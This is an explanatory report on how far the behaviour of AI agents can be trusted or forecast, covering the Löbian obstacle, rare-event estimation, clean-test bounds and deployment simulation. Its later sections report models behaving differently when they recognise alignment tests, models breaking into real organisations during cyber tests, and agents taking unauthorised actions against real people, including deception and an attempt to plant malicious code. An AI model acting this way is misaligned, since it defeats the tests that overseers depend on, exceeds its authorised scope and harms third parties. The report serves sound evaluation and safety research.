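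To infer good results from an agent's competence, we need to know what it aims at and how able it is. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written the procedure by which it chose moves, and they could learn how able it was from its games. A beginner also wants to win, but that doesn't make winning likely. If someone reversed Deep Blue's scoring of positions, its moves would be just as hard to predict, but we should expect it to lose.

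### Approving a successor by proof

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on an agent that must decide whether to replace itself with a more capable version. They argue that the agent has to reason about its successor abstractly, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. They call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. It differs from Ulysses' sophisticated planning, which required him to work out his later choice before he made the earlier one.

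*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default course of action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. The component can suggest a different action, but only with a formal proof that the new action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default.

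One possible action is to install a successor that works in the same way. The agent would like to approve it with this argument:

1. Whatever the successor observes, it will either take its own default action or take one that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Anything the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever it does will be at least as good as its default.
4. The successor's default is at least as good as the present agent's default.
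5. So installing the successor is at least as good as the present agent's default.

The agent doesn't need to know which action the successor will take, because the argument covers all of them. We can reasonably argue this way about the agent, and Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to do so too. But the agent can't prove the second step if its successor uses the same formal system.

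### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Call the formal system T, and suppose it is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The second step requires T to prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for each relevant statement φ. Löb's theorem implies that T can prove this only if it already proves φ.

The proof resembles the halting-problem argument in that it uses self-reference. Let S be a statement equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ".

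- If T proved S, it could also check that proof and so prove that it proves S. From these two it would get φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
- Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Putting the two together, it proves "if T proves S, then φ". But that is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S.
- T can check that it has proved S, and so it proves φ.

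If φ is a contradiction, "if T proves φ, then φ" means that T is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if T proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

We can't solve the problem by adding to T an axiom that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove everything, including 0 = 1. In Fallenstein and Soares's setting, it would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, so the agent would accept any of them.

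An agent using a stronger system can, however, justify trusting a weaker one. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, let T₁ add the assumption that what T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven replacements, the current agent uses T₀ and can't justify another successor in this way. It is odd that the systems get weaker when the agents should be getting better at reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

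The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* gives a small example. Agents take one turn each, choosing whether to continue, quit or explode. Continuing earns 1 on the first turn, ½ on the second, ¼ on the third and so on, and passes the choice to the next agent. Quitting ends the series and earns nothing, while exploding ends it and loses 10. Each agent cares about the total from its own turn onwards, so they should all continue, which gives the first agent a total of 2.

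Each agent acts on the first suitable proof it finds. Suppose each starts by looking for a proof that exploding would be worth more than -10. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, so none of them would explode. But every statement has a proof in an inconsistent system, and the first agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't rule out that the second agent will explode, and it quits. If the agents all look first for a proof that continuing is good enough, they continue, which Löb's theorem helps to show. Their trust in each other therefore depends on the order in which they consider their options, which is not reassuring.

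### Putting things off forever

Trusting a successor too readily causes a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a button at some point. It can press the button now or wait, unchanged, until the next moment. It reasons that waiting is safe, because its later self will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed eventually. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

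This is called the procrastination paradox. Professor Procrastinate could put off her review every morning by the same reasoning. An agent that uses ordinary set theory escapes the paradox because it can't prove that its successor is trustworthy, so it presses the button itself. A solution to the Löbian obstacle therefore has to allow enough trust for an agent to approve a good successor, without letting the agent put off its task forever.

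Some partial solutions exist. Fallenstein found an infinite series of systems in which each can trust the next, so the agent never runs out of systems. This trust covers only certain statements, such as "up to any given time, the program has not destroyed the world", which a computer could check for each particular time. Another technique, model polymorphism, also allows limited trust. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) showed how to implement it in a theorem prover, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs, but they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of very large infinite sets.

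The post *Vingean Reflection*, written after a MIRI workshop, reports that model polymorphism avoids both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. According to the post, though, most of the agents studied so far still couldn't trust their own notes. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later it finds the entry and concludes that it must have proved the theorem. It can't conclude that the theorem is true, for the same reason that it can't trust a successor, so it would have to prove the theorem again.

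These are obstacles to certainty by proof, which people rarely have about anyone. Stella can be 95 per cent confident in the specialist because of the specialist's record, without proving that all the specialist's conclusions are true. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, although they think it suits reasoning about a program's code. Probabilities don't remove every difficulty either, since a probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and others designed to get around Löb's theorem turned out to have almost the same procrastination problem.

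Researchers still work on both approaches. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from fully certifying a successor and settles for approximate trust over a limited period. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a program's changes to itself should come with proofs of particular properties, which is less demanding than proving that all its reasoning is sound. Others select successors by performance, but the right kind of performance may be hard to measure. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' scores on programming tests and how much the agents can go on to improve themselves.

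### When one agent trusts another

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. The idea is also intended to apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI system.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the act an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. They prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects the results. They find this unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything its later self will do, so the question of whether to trust that later self does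 not arise.

In the other version, the agent chooses one act at a time, which allows for Vingean uncertainty but creates coordination problems. For example, suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected value in dollars is 5r for red and 10(1 - r) for green. It will therefore press red whenever r is above two thirds, although pressing green both times would be better. Stella has a similar problem if she leaves Bob alone only because she expects not to finish.

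Demski and colleagues assume that such problems don't arise and that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. The agent knows that its later act will be whatever its decision rule selects, but not which act that is. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This captures what the Deep Blue example suggested, but it requires a strong assumption. They acknowledge that one of their assumptions requires the agent to know or overestimate the value of its best later act before knowing what the act is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, whereas a chess rating only indicates how well you play on average. They call the results sketches and think the theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice.

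Demski has since turned to a question closer to the work of AI companies. According to his profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, he now asks when a reasoner representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust one representing progress in AI. The beliefs of both reasoners improve as they think for longer.

### Trusting one's own later judgement

A person can also expect her later self to know better without knowing what she will conclude. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed such a principle, called reflection. If you suppose that your credence in something will be x tomorrow, then on that supposition your credence in it today should also be x.

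Today's credence should therefore equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose Stella will see a blood test result tomorrow that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the result is positive, she expects to be 60 per cent confident that Bob needs the second injection, and if it is negative, 20 per cent. Her credence today should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. This example is adapted from one with abstract events in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024).

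The principle always holds for someone who expects to revise her credences by conditioning on what she learns. It fails when she has reason to expect that she will revise them in some other way. If Stella knows that after four drinks she will be 90 per cent sure she can drive safely, she shouldn't now be 90 per cent sure that she could drive safely then. If she knows that by next year she will have forgotten what she ate today, she needn't be less confident about it now.

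Zollman and Dorst consider someone who will become certain that a coin landed heads if it does, but will stay at 50 per cent if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 0.5 today, but her average future credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If she knows her own credences and trades bets at matching prices, a bookmaker can make $0.50 from her however the coin lands. Today he pays her $0.50 for a ticket that returns $1 on heads. If her price is still $0.50 tomorrow, he knows the coin landed tails and sells her two such tickets.

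Violating reflection is less clearly irrational for people who are unsure what their own credences are. Zollman and Dorst think such a person might violate the principle and still be coherent, especially if she doesn't reliably act on her credences. Whether this would be rational is still in dispute.

For Stella, the larger limitation of reflection is that it concerns only beliefs. She might rightly expect to be a better judge tomorrow of whether Bob needs the second injection, and still doubt that she will stay to give it.

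### Competence and the wrong aim

An observer can recognise competence without knowing what it is for. In an example from Arbital, we find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We might infer that its designers were very intelligent and that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. We could then expect the machine to do *something* successfully, but we'd have no reason to expect the result to be good for us.

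The effect of a wrong aim is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an agent achieves whatever it aims at with probability c, and there is a probability a that its aim is the one we want. Achieving the right aim is worth +10, achieving the wrong one is worth -10, and failure is worth 0, the same as not using the agent. The expected value of using it is

c × [10a - 10(1 - a)] = 10c(2a - 1).

| | Moderate ability (c = 0.5) | High ability (c = 0.9) |
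|---|---|---|
| Aim probably right (a = 0.9) | +4 | +7.2 |
| Aim probably wrong (a = 0.4) | -1 | -1.8 |

Greater ability raises the expected value if a is above its break-even value and lowers it if a is below. It doesn't change the break-even value itself, which is 0.5 here. If achieving the wrong aim were worth -1,000 instead, the break-even value would rise to 1,000 / 1,010, or slightly more than 0.99, and we would need to be very sure of the agent's aim before its competence could count in its favour.

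A formal proof doesn't remove this risk. Fallenstein and Soares's agent proves that a successor will do at least as well as the default by a given measure of utility. If the measure omits something important, the proof can be valid and the result still terrible. Similarly, an agent that trusts its later self in Demski's sense doesn't want to change that self, so it doesn't want to correct bad aims either.

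Past results are some evidence of an agent's aims. Arbital suggests that if a simple description fits the results of an agent's earlier actions, we can infer that the agent was aiming for those results and expect similar ones. But more than one aim may fit. Suppose the hospital rewards Bob's specialist for patients who go home quickly. As long as the patients who recover fastest also leave soonest, her record looks the same whether she cares about recovery or the reward. If Bob turns out to need a long stay, the two aims would lead her to choose different treatments, and her skill will help him only if she cares about his recovery. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its aim into the program, but nobody does this for a trained AI system, so developers have to look for evidence of its aim in its behaviour and internal workings.

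## How much can be known in advance about what a learned AI policy will do?

A developer deciding whether to release a trained AI system can put thousands of copies of it in the same situation and count how often they do each thing. This is one advantage over the colleague forecasting Stella's conduct, who has only one Stella to observe.

A developer may want to forecast a single act, such as how the system will answer a particular request. They may instead want to forecast a rate, such as how many requests in a million lead to a harmful answer, or the total harm the system will do in a year. A developer who can forecast one of these may be unable to forecast the others.

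### A policy that nobody wrote

Unlike Deep Blue's programmers, the developers of a large language model write only the procedure that trains it. They design a network, collect data and decide how to score the network's outputs. An algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the score. The trained model uses these weights to give every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, a probability based on the text so far. It usually then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This rule for choosing each token is the model's policy. Nobody chose the individual weights or can tell what the model will do just by reading them.

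Writing the policy out as a list is impossible too. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that even GPT-2 Small, tiny by current standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That allows about 10⁴⁷ different outputs of ten tokens.

Training shapes the policy most directly in situations like those in the training data, because that is where the algorithm corrected it. Elsewhere, many policies may fit the data equally well. Suppose a situation consists of ten yes-or-no facts, giving 1,024 possible situations, and training has fixed which of two acts the system performs in 1,000 of them. Then 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, policies agree on those 1,000 situations and differ only in the other 24. Training is more likely to produce some of these policies than others, which is why trained systems often behave sensibly in new situations.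 Still, the developers can't tell from a perfect training score which of the 17 million they have.

### What behaviour in one setting implies about another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly how much an observer can infer about a new setting from watching a system in a familiar one. They make three assumptions:

- The system behaves as if it had a world model, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
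- The system is "grounded" in the familiar setting, which means that its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of each decision there.
- The observer knows how each decision turns out in the familiar setting, and in what circumstances, but can't see the world model.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The patient's blood pressure also matters, and takes the value 0 or 1. Normally 40 per cent of patients have the value 1. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to 1. They describe two world models that match everything the observer has seen but differ on these new patients.

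| Setting | Patients who do well on A | Patients who do well on B | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patients, either world model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which of these world models the system has, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose. She can, however, put limits on B's advantage over A. The second drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already 1. Half of them do well on either treatment and the other half do well only on B, so this group adds 0.2 to B's advantage across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond with a blood pressure of 1. They could all do well only on A, or all do well only on B, so they could shift B's advantage by up to 0.6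 in either direction. In the system's world model, therefore, B's advantage lies between -0.4 and +0.8.

In simple cases like this one, let q be the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure, and g the advantage B gets from them. The system's estimate of B's advantage must lie between g - (1 - q) and g + (1 - q). The observer can be sure it will choose B only if g is greater than 1 - q. If q were 0.9 and g were still 0.2, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, and she could rule out A. So the forecast is reliable when cases like the new ones were already common in the old setting.

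Bellot and colleagues also show that watching the system in several settings can narrow the range. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, the range is -1 to +1, and nothing she saw before rules out either treatment. In another variation, the hospital moves the system to older patients, 90 per cent of whom have a blood pressure of 1, without knowing what else differs about them. The range is then -0.55 to +1.

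The system may also have learned to pursue something slightly different from what the hospital measures. Suppose that whenever a patient counts as healthy by the hospital's measure, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the patient also counts as healthy by the system's. For patients on the second drug, the range was -0.4 to +0.8, and it widens to between -0.64 and +0.82. If nobody knows how the two measures are related, the range is again -1 to +1.

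These ranges cover every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones. A doctor might reasonably doubt that a treatment that helps 60 per cent of ordinary patients would do worse than its rival once their blood pressure changed. Researchers may also learn something from the system's internal workings, which the theorems leave out. But real systems don't reliably maximize anything, and developers seldom know exactly how a new setting will differ from the old one. The results therefore give no estimate of how often forecasts about new settings go wrong, but they show that no amount of good behaviour in one setting can by itself guarantee good behaviour in another.

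### Asking the system what it would do

A developer could also ask a language model to forecast its own behaviour. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald tried a version of this with 21 openly available models. They asked each model about sentences and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave to those sentences. They found no evidence that a model had better access to its own probabilities than a very similar model would have.

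An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about how they would respond to a prompt, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour and asked it the same questions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it was using something besides the behaviour the second model was trained on. This worked on simple tasks but not when the behaviour was more complex.

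The two experiments tested different abilities, and only Binder and colleagues trained their models to make forecasts, so the results may not conflict. But neither result supports relying on a model's forecast of its own behaviour in a long and unfamiliar task. Self-prediction would also be subject to the logical limit on announced forecasts, since a model that reads its own forecast may change its behaviour in response.

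When the developer can recreate a situation, running a copy of the policy is a simpler way to predict a single act than self-prediction. The copy will do the same thing if it receives exactly the same input and random draws and the software is deterministic. Running many copies with fresh random draws shows how likely each response is. Self-prediction would be more useful where running a copy is dangerous or the developer can't reproduce the situation, but it is also hardest to check in those cases.

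### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a system fails with probability f each time somebody uses it. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 - f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

(1 - f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Since ln(1 - f) is very close to -f when f is small, taking logarithms gives f ≈ 3/n. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

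| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day it allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

So ten thousand clean tests are still consistent with about 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. This is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. To show with the same confidence that failures will average no more than one a day, a developer would need about three million clean tests. A million uses a day is also modest. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day.

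The calculation requires the tests to be independent and to resemble actual use. We learn much less from ten thousand slight variations on one request than from ten thousand separate requests.

The number of times the developer tries each request also matters. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, without using any tricks to get round their safety training. When the models always chose the most likely next token, which gives a single answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

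Some of this increase could come from errors by the other model, which judged whether answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has about a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless answers. When failures are very rare, a developer has to know the judge's error rate at least as precisely as the system's failure rate.

### Failures too rare to see

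A developer can use importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for it to happen. The developer alters the model so that it fails more often, collects failures from the altered model, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's failure rate is then 0.2 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

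Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity as it runs by adding a pattern associated with harmful answers. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and they typically need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting does. They also found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

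Yang and colleagues alter the model's weights instead, and have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their tests on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 16) of the truth on average. That is impressive for events that ordinary testing would almost never produce. But they used models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and chose events whose true probability they could check independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. An event such as an agent deleting important data is much harder to define and to check.

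An altered model may also never produce some kinds of failure that the original can, and the estimate will then usually be too low because it leaves them out. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which methods that search for inputs that trigger a failure often find none for the rarest targets and return an estimate of zero. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead. They repeatedly shift their effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure, judging this from the model's internal activity. They report better efficiency than simple counting on both small and large models, though a failure that gives no early sign would presumably still be hard to find.

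### Extrapolating to more requests

These methods estimate how likely a failure is on a given request, but a developer also needs to know about requests nobody has made yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how bad the worst request will be when a model receives many more requests than it did in testing.

They first measure each test request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives them information even from requests that have never produced a failure. They then use only the ten highest values to estimate how fast the extremes grow as the number of requests increases. They assume that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law.

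Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of about 10⁻³. The exponent halves, from −6 to −3, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3 per cent, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18 per cent. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures.

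When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all their main tests of the worst request, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. This is an advantage because underestimates are the more dangerous error here.

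However, they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and a forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the test set. For most of the misuse forecasts, they also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. Above all, they assumed that later requests would be of the same kind as the test requests, but people trying to misuse a system change their requests when the first ones fail.

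### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model answer instead. The developers count the unwanted behaviours in the new answers and use the result as a forecast, which they can check after release against what the new model does.

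OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations and recorded its forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, before release. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. Across all the models in the study, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half in the GPT-5.4 study, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

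This is probably the best evidence so far that developers can forecast rates of ordinary misbehaviour, although it comes from a company assessing its own method on its own data. Outsiders can make similar forecasts from a public collection of conversations, but less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

The largest errors were about ten times as big as the typical one. OpenAI attributes many of them to imperfect simulation, for example of web searches whose results have since changed. For tasks where an AI agent uses many tools, the company had another language model imitate the tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, a second system did no better than chance at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

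The method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost five times a day. The method also relies on past conversations, and people may use a more capable model for things they never asked of the old one.

### Systems that recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give another reason why most tests reveal little about how models behave in use: models can generally recognise these tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, the model labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, but almost 100 per cent of the items in traditional test sets.

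Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is good evidence that it can. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly withholding information a task called for. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Covert actions became less common when the researchers edited the reasoning to make this awareness more prominent, and more common when they removed it.

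A clean test record can be much weaker evidence if the system recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 500 then provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 3/10,000 to 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, so a million uses a day could include 6,000 failures instead of 300. If the system recognises every test, even an unlimited number of them provides no evidence about its behaviour in use.

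A model can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic models broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. One model, Mythos 5, noted in its reasoning that the systems seemed real, then went back to treating them as part of a simulation. An older model recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer one stopped. A developer therefore can't assume that a system will always behave better in tests than in use, or that a model will respond like its predecessor.

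### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, disclosed a related incident. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an AI agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

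Unauthorised actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but this figure depends on the mix of models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3 per cent). The other five models took none in a total of 44 runs, although by the 3/n rule their true rate could still be nearly 7 per cent.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It hadn't specifically told the agents not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within its permitted scope. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task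 properly.

The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The usual margin of error around 8 per cent would be misleading, since it assumes that the runs are separate draws from the same distribution.

Anthropic's review shows how much the figure can vary with the conditions. The company found its three break-ins by checking 141,006 test runs, according to Help Net Security. That rate, about one in 47,000, is nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's. The two organisations were counting different things under different conditions, so neither figure can be used to correct the other or to estimate how often people will see such behaviour in ordinary use. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

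### From a failure rate to total harm

To forecast total harm, a developer has to multiply the number of uses by the failure rate, the share of failures that get past other safeguards, and the average harm done by those that do. The failure rate is only one of these four factors, and the policy alone doesn't determine the other three. In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer refused it. If a less careful maintainer had accepted the code, the same act by the same policy would have been far more harmful.

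The average harm is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, because a few failures may account for most of it. Suppose a system is used a million times a day and fails once in 10,000 uses, and safeguards stop 90 of the 100 daily failures. If each of the remaining ten does 1 unit of harm, the total is 10 units a day. Now suppose that one failure in 1,000 does 1,000,000 units of harm instead, and that safeguards stop 90% of these too. They add an average of 10,000 units a day, although they occur only once in ten million uses and get past the safeguards only once in a hundred days.

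In this example, a developer could measure the rate of ordinary failures almost perfectly and still underestimate the total harm by a factor of 1,000, because the serious failures are 50 times rarer than the rarest that OpenAI's replay method can be expected to measure. Importance sampling might be able to estimate such low rates, but researchers have confirmed its accuracy there only for small models and simple events.

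Failures may also happen close together. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour too rare to appear in testing can become common once a system is widely used. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a request that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. A hundred failures in one afternoon may be unmanageable even if the same number spread over a year would not be.

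Forecasts are best for rates of fairly common behaviour in familiar conditions, where they can now realistically come within a factor of two. A developer can often forecast a single act by running copies of the system in a close enough recreation of the situation. There is no comparable record of accurate forecasts for total harm, which depends on the rarest failures and on what other people do. Developers can usually put a limit on that harm more easily than they can forecast it, for instance by restricting what the system can reach or how many people can use it at first.

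## What could justify using an AI policy whose behaviour is not fully known?

A developer deciding whether to release a trained model is in an easier position than Stella in one respect. The model's later acts aren't the developer's own choices, so forecasting them doesn't interfere with deciding them. But unlike a weather forecaster, the developer can influence what it forecasts. It chose the data and the scoring that produced the policy, and it can retrain the model, restrict what the model can access, or decide not to release it.

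Securitists say Stella should treat a later act as fixed only if nothing she could decide now would change it. By the same standard, a developer can treat the current version's failure rate as fixed and estimate it, but the developer still chooses whether to release that version. If another month of training would halve the failure rate, the developer can't justify releasing the model today just by showing that releasing it today is better than never releasing it.

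### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose each use of a model is worth 1 and each failure costs 10,000. If the model fails with probability f, the average value of a use is

1 - 10,000f,

which is positive only when f is below 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n bound, a developer can be 95 per cent confident of this only after more than 30,000 clean tests. After 10,000 clean tests the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, and each use would then lose 2. After 60,000, each use gains at least 0.5 at any rate within the bound.

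This is stricter than maximizing expected value because it uses the highest plausible failure rate instead of the average one. If every rate from 0 to 1 had seemed equally likely before testing, the average after n tests without a failure would be 1/(n + 2), and about 10,000 tests would be enough. But there is no particular reason to start from that assumption, and the bound doesn't require any assumption about how likely each rate was before testing.

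More generally, if each use brings a benefit b and a failure does harm C, the developer needs more than 3C/b tests with no failures. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so the developer needs about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000.

Tests are also weaker evidence if a developer responds to each failure by trying another model. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests. If a developer tests up to 20 such models and releases the first one that passes, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck.

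### When the calculation breaks down

The tests also have to resemble real use. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A dog that almost always sits when its owner tells it to has a strong disposition to sit, but the disposition isn't very robust if the dog ignores everyone else. Clean tests show that the model's disposition to behave well is strong in the conditions tested. If 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind the tests left out, and the model fails in 2 per cent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 2 in 10,000, and each use loses at least 1 on average, however many tests the model has passed. If the model recognises 95 per cent of tests as tests and always behaves well in them, the developer needs 600,000 clean tests to get 30,000 useful ones.

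The calculation also needs a figure for C. If the worst failure would cost 10 million instead of 10,000, the developer needs 30 million clean tests, and if nobody can put a limit on the cost, no number of tests is enough. Using an average cost doesn't help when rare failures account for most of it. Suppose failures costing 10,000 happen once in 100,000 uses, failures costing 100,000 happen once in a million, and so on, each ten times as costly and a tenth as likely. Each size of failure then lowers the expected value of a use by 0.1, so ten sizes cancel the whole benefit. The tenth would happen once in 100 trillion uses, which is too rare for any developer to test for.

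The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, makes a similar distinction about accidents during training. He finds some expected interference with other people's systems acceptable if the damage is well within what OpenAI can pay and OpenAI does pay for it. He thinks the situation is very different if the accident might wreck the internet. The payment condition matters because expected value adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them, so a release can have a positive expected value even when the developer and its customers take the gains and strangers bear the losses.

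### Safety cases

If the developer can limit the harm, it needs to know much less about the model. Suppose an agent tidies a hospital's appointment records. It works on a copy, has no internet connection, and can't change the real records until a clerk approves the changes. The worst it can do then is waste the clerk's time, a loss of 50. By the same formula, just over 150 clean tests are enough, and 300 would make each use worth at least 0.5.

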